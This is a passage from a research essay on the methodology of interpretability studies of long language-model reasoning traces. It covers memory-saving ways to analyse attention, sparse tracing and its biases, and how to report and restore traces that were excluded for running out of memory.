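Attention maps allow a bigger memory saving, because many studies need only a summary of them. Receiver-head scores, for instance, use the average attention between pairs of sentences. Software can compute those averages block by block, as FlashAttention does with each head's output. A trace of 16,384 tokens has about 560 sentences at 29 tokens per sentence, the figure in Bogdan and colleagues' data. Storing the averages for all heads takes 0.7 GB, compared with 618 GB for the full maps, although the computation still grows with the square of the trace's length.

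*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recomputes activations and attention to estimate how much each prompt token raises or lowers the probability of a fixed response. Its extra memory grows only in proportion to length. In 16 tests with Qwen3-8B, peak memory was 18.8 GB, including about 16 GB for the model's weights. The method traces influence back to the prompt, so it can't replace an analysis of links between reasoning steps.

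Recomputation is the best of the four methods for analyses that can use it. It introduces almost no error. Results may differ slightly in rounding, which matters only for measures that pick a single largest value when two are nearly equal. On short traces, results with and without recomputation should agree almost exactly, and a larger difference would indicate a bug.

A measurement that fits in memory may still be less accurate on longer traces. Pan, Liu and colleagues report in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* that existing attribution methods become less faithful with long reasoning, because they give intermediate tokens credit that should go to the original input.

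### Saving selected layers or positions

When an analysis needs individual attention weights instead of summaries, researchers can save the weights for only some tokens. Keeping one row in 32 of every attention map reduces 618 GB to 19 GB.

If researchers choose the rows at random, they are using two-phase sampling again, within a single trace. An average over rows remains unbiased but becomes noisier. Keeping only the last rows would bias the result towards the end of the trace, where the model is often checking or restating its answer.

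Selecting layers is riskier because researchers who keep the layers that matter most in short traces could miss others that matter only in long ones. They can avoid this by running the model over the same text several times and saving different layers each time. To test either kind of selection, they can save everything for a set of shorter traces, apply the selection afterwards, and measure how much the results change and whether the error grows with length.

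### Sparse-attention tracing

Sparse tracing keeps only the strongest attention links. *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (2025) notes that very few tokens usually receive most of the attention, so the remaining links may add little.

*Stream* (Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to traces from a distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, dividing each trace into blocks of 32 tokens. For each block, the software repeatedly halves the regions it is searching and keeps the most promising, until it has a fixed number of earlier blocks. The researchers chose the smallest number that left the model's next two tokens unchanged.

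In traces of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens, this removed 97–99% of the links. The resulting record used 28,000 to 68,000 times less memory than the full maps and still showed peaks at influential passages.

The main new error is that pruning removes a larger share of earlier blocks late in a trace. If the software keeps ten earlier blocks for each block, it keeps about a third of those available at token 1,000 but only 3% at token 10,000. In a separate test with Gemma 3 1B, stronger pruning made the model fail to retrieve facts that appeared late in texts longer than 8,000 tokens. Rosser and colleagues suggest varying the number of blocks kept according to position.

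The two-token test may also miss links that mattered earlier in the trace, such as those behind a correction in the middle. In the researchers' checks, a model that reproduced two tokens usually reproduced the whole output, but this doesn't show that pruning kept every important link. Pruning also removes weak links, which can make a head look more selective than it is and would inflate its receiver-head score.

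For calibration, researchers should compare pruned and full maps on traces short enough to compute both, using the same pruning rate as in the long traces. They should make this comparison separately for early and late positions, and for heads with concentrated and diffuse attention.

Rosser and colleagues also found different receiver heads in traces of different lengths. In shorter traces, the heads attended most to computation, and in longer ones to planning, uncertainty and self-checking as well. This is some evidence that dropping long traces could change which heads a study identifies, although they say the result needs further work.

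*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) changes the model instead of the analysis. After further training, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model used only about 0.4% of its attention links and scored almost as well as before on two retrieval tests. However, the retrained model may not work the same way as the original. The study tested contexts of up to 8,192 tokens and calls interpretability at 64,000 to 128,000 tokens an open challenge.

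### Combining rough and exact measurements

Calibration on short traces can't rule out an error that appears only in long ones. Researchers can check for this by applying the approximate method to every long trace and the exact method to a random sample of them. If $a_i$ is the approximate value for trace $i$ and $x_i$ the exact one, the estimated average for $N$ long traces, $n$ of them sampled, is

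$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{sampled}} (x_i - a_i)$$

In the worked example, suppose windows give an average redundancy of 34% for all 100 long traces. In the 20 traces with exact measurements, the exact value is on average 4 points lower than the window estimate, and the differences have a standard deviation of 8 points. The corrected estimate is then 30%, with a standard error of 1.6 points, compared with 5.0 for the 20 exact measurements alone. The correction works even if the approximate method is biased, as long as its results are closely related to the exact ones.

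### What a paper should report

Clinical trials have a standard for reporting who is missing from an analysis. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists 30 items that every trial report should include, along with a diagram of how many participants remain at each stage. Researchers should state who each analysis includes, how they handled missing data, and how many participants in each group have data for each outcome. A review of 16,604 trials found that those published in journals endorsing the standard reported 25 of 27 items more completely, though this doesn't prove the standard was the cause.

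An interpretability study could report the same information in a small table. This one is invented.

| Stage | Traces | Questions left | Tokens | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 1,000 | 100 | At least 8.0 million | 72% |
| Removed: reached the cap of 32,000 tokens | 50 | 98 | At least 1.6 million | No answer |
| Removed: out of memory | 150 | 91 | 2.4 million | 50% |
| Analysed | 800 | 91 | 4.0 million | 80% |

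The study lost only 20% of its traces, but these held at least half of its tokens and included every trace for nine questions. Readers would not know this if they were told only that some traces exceeded GPU memory.

Researchers should list each filter in its own row, in the order they applied it, with a separate table for each model they compare. They should also report the difficulty of the dropped traces, using either official levels or the model's success rate on each question. For out-of-memory exclusions, they should include the GPU's memory and the batch size.

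Researchers should state in their headline claim whether they averaged over traces or tokens, and which traces they included. "On average, 60% of a trace is redundant, among traces of up to 5,000 tokens" is a different claim from "60% of the model's reasoning tokens are redundant". If they also publish the identifiers and lengths of the traces they dropped, others can measure those traces later.

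### Restoring the traces behind a published result

The decisive experiment is to measure the traces that a published study left out and see whether its finding changes. Scalena and colleagues' commitment boundary is a good candidate because their study dropped out-of-memory traces from two models, and the boundary can be measured by forced answering, which doesn't require attention maps.

Measuring long traces may not require a larger GPU. Processing one 16,384-token trace with Qwen3-14B takes about 28 GB for the weights and 3 GB for the key-value cache, so an out-of-memory error on an 80 GB GPU would probably come from processing many partial traces at once. Smaller batches might prevent it.

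The researchers would first reproduce the published figure with the original exclusions, then add the out-of-memory traces. They would leave the other filters unchanged, except that both versions should use all valid attempts instead of at most four per question. They should also run every trace on the same hardware, so that differences in hardware can't explain a change in the result.

Traces that hit the token cap belong in a separate step, because restoring them requires generating more text, which tests the effect of the cap rather than the memory limit.

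Before looking at the results, the researchers should write down their prediction that the boundary comes relatively later in the restored traces, along with the smallest change they would consider important. If redundancy has a standard deviation of 25 points, about 50 restored traces would give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference from the kept traces. They would need more if many of the traces came from the same few questions.

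The experiment could also show which statistical corrections work. The researchers would apply weighting by question, a selection model and a sensitivity analysis to the kept traces alone, then compare each result with the full data. Kiragga, Castelnuovo and colleagues (2013), in *Comparison of Methods for Correction of Mortality Estimates for Loss to Follow-Up*, aimed to validate corrections for HIV patients lost to follow-up in the same way, using a group whose deaths were all on record.

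If the boundary didn't move, that would support the published figure for these models and questions, but it would provide little evidence about attention heads. A second experiment could study receiver heads, computing sentence averages block by block so that every finished trace fits in memory. The researchers would rank the heads with and without the long traces, then switch off the top heads from each ranking to see which set matters more on hard problems.
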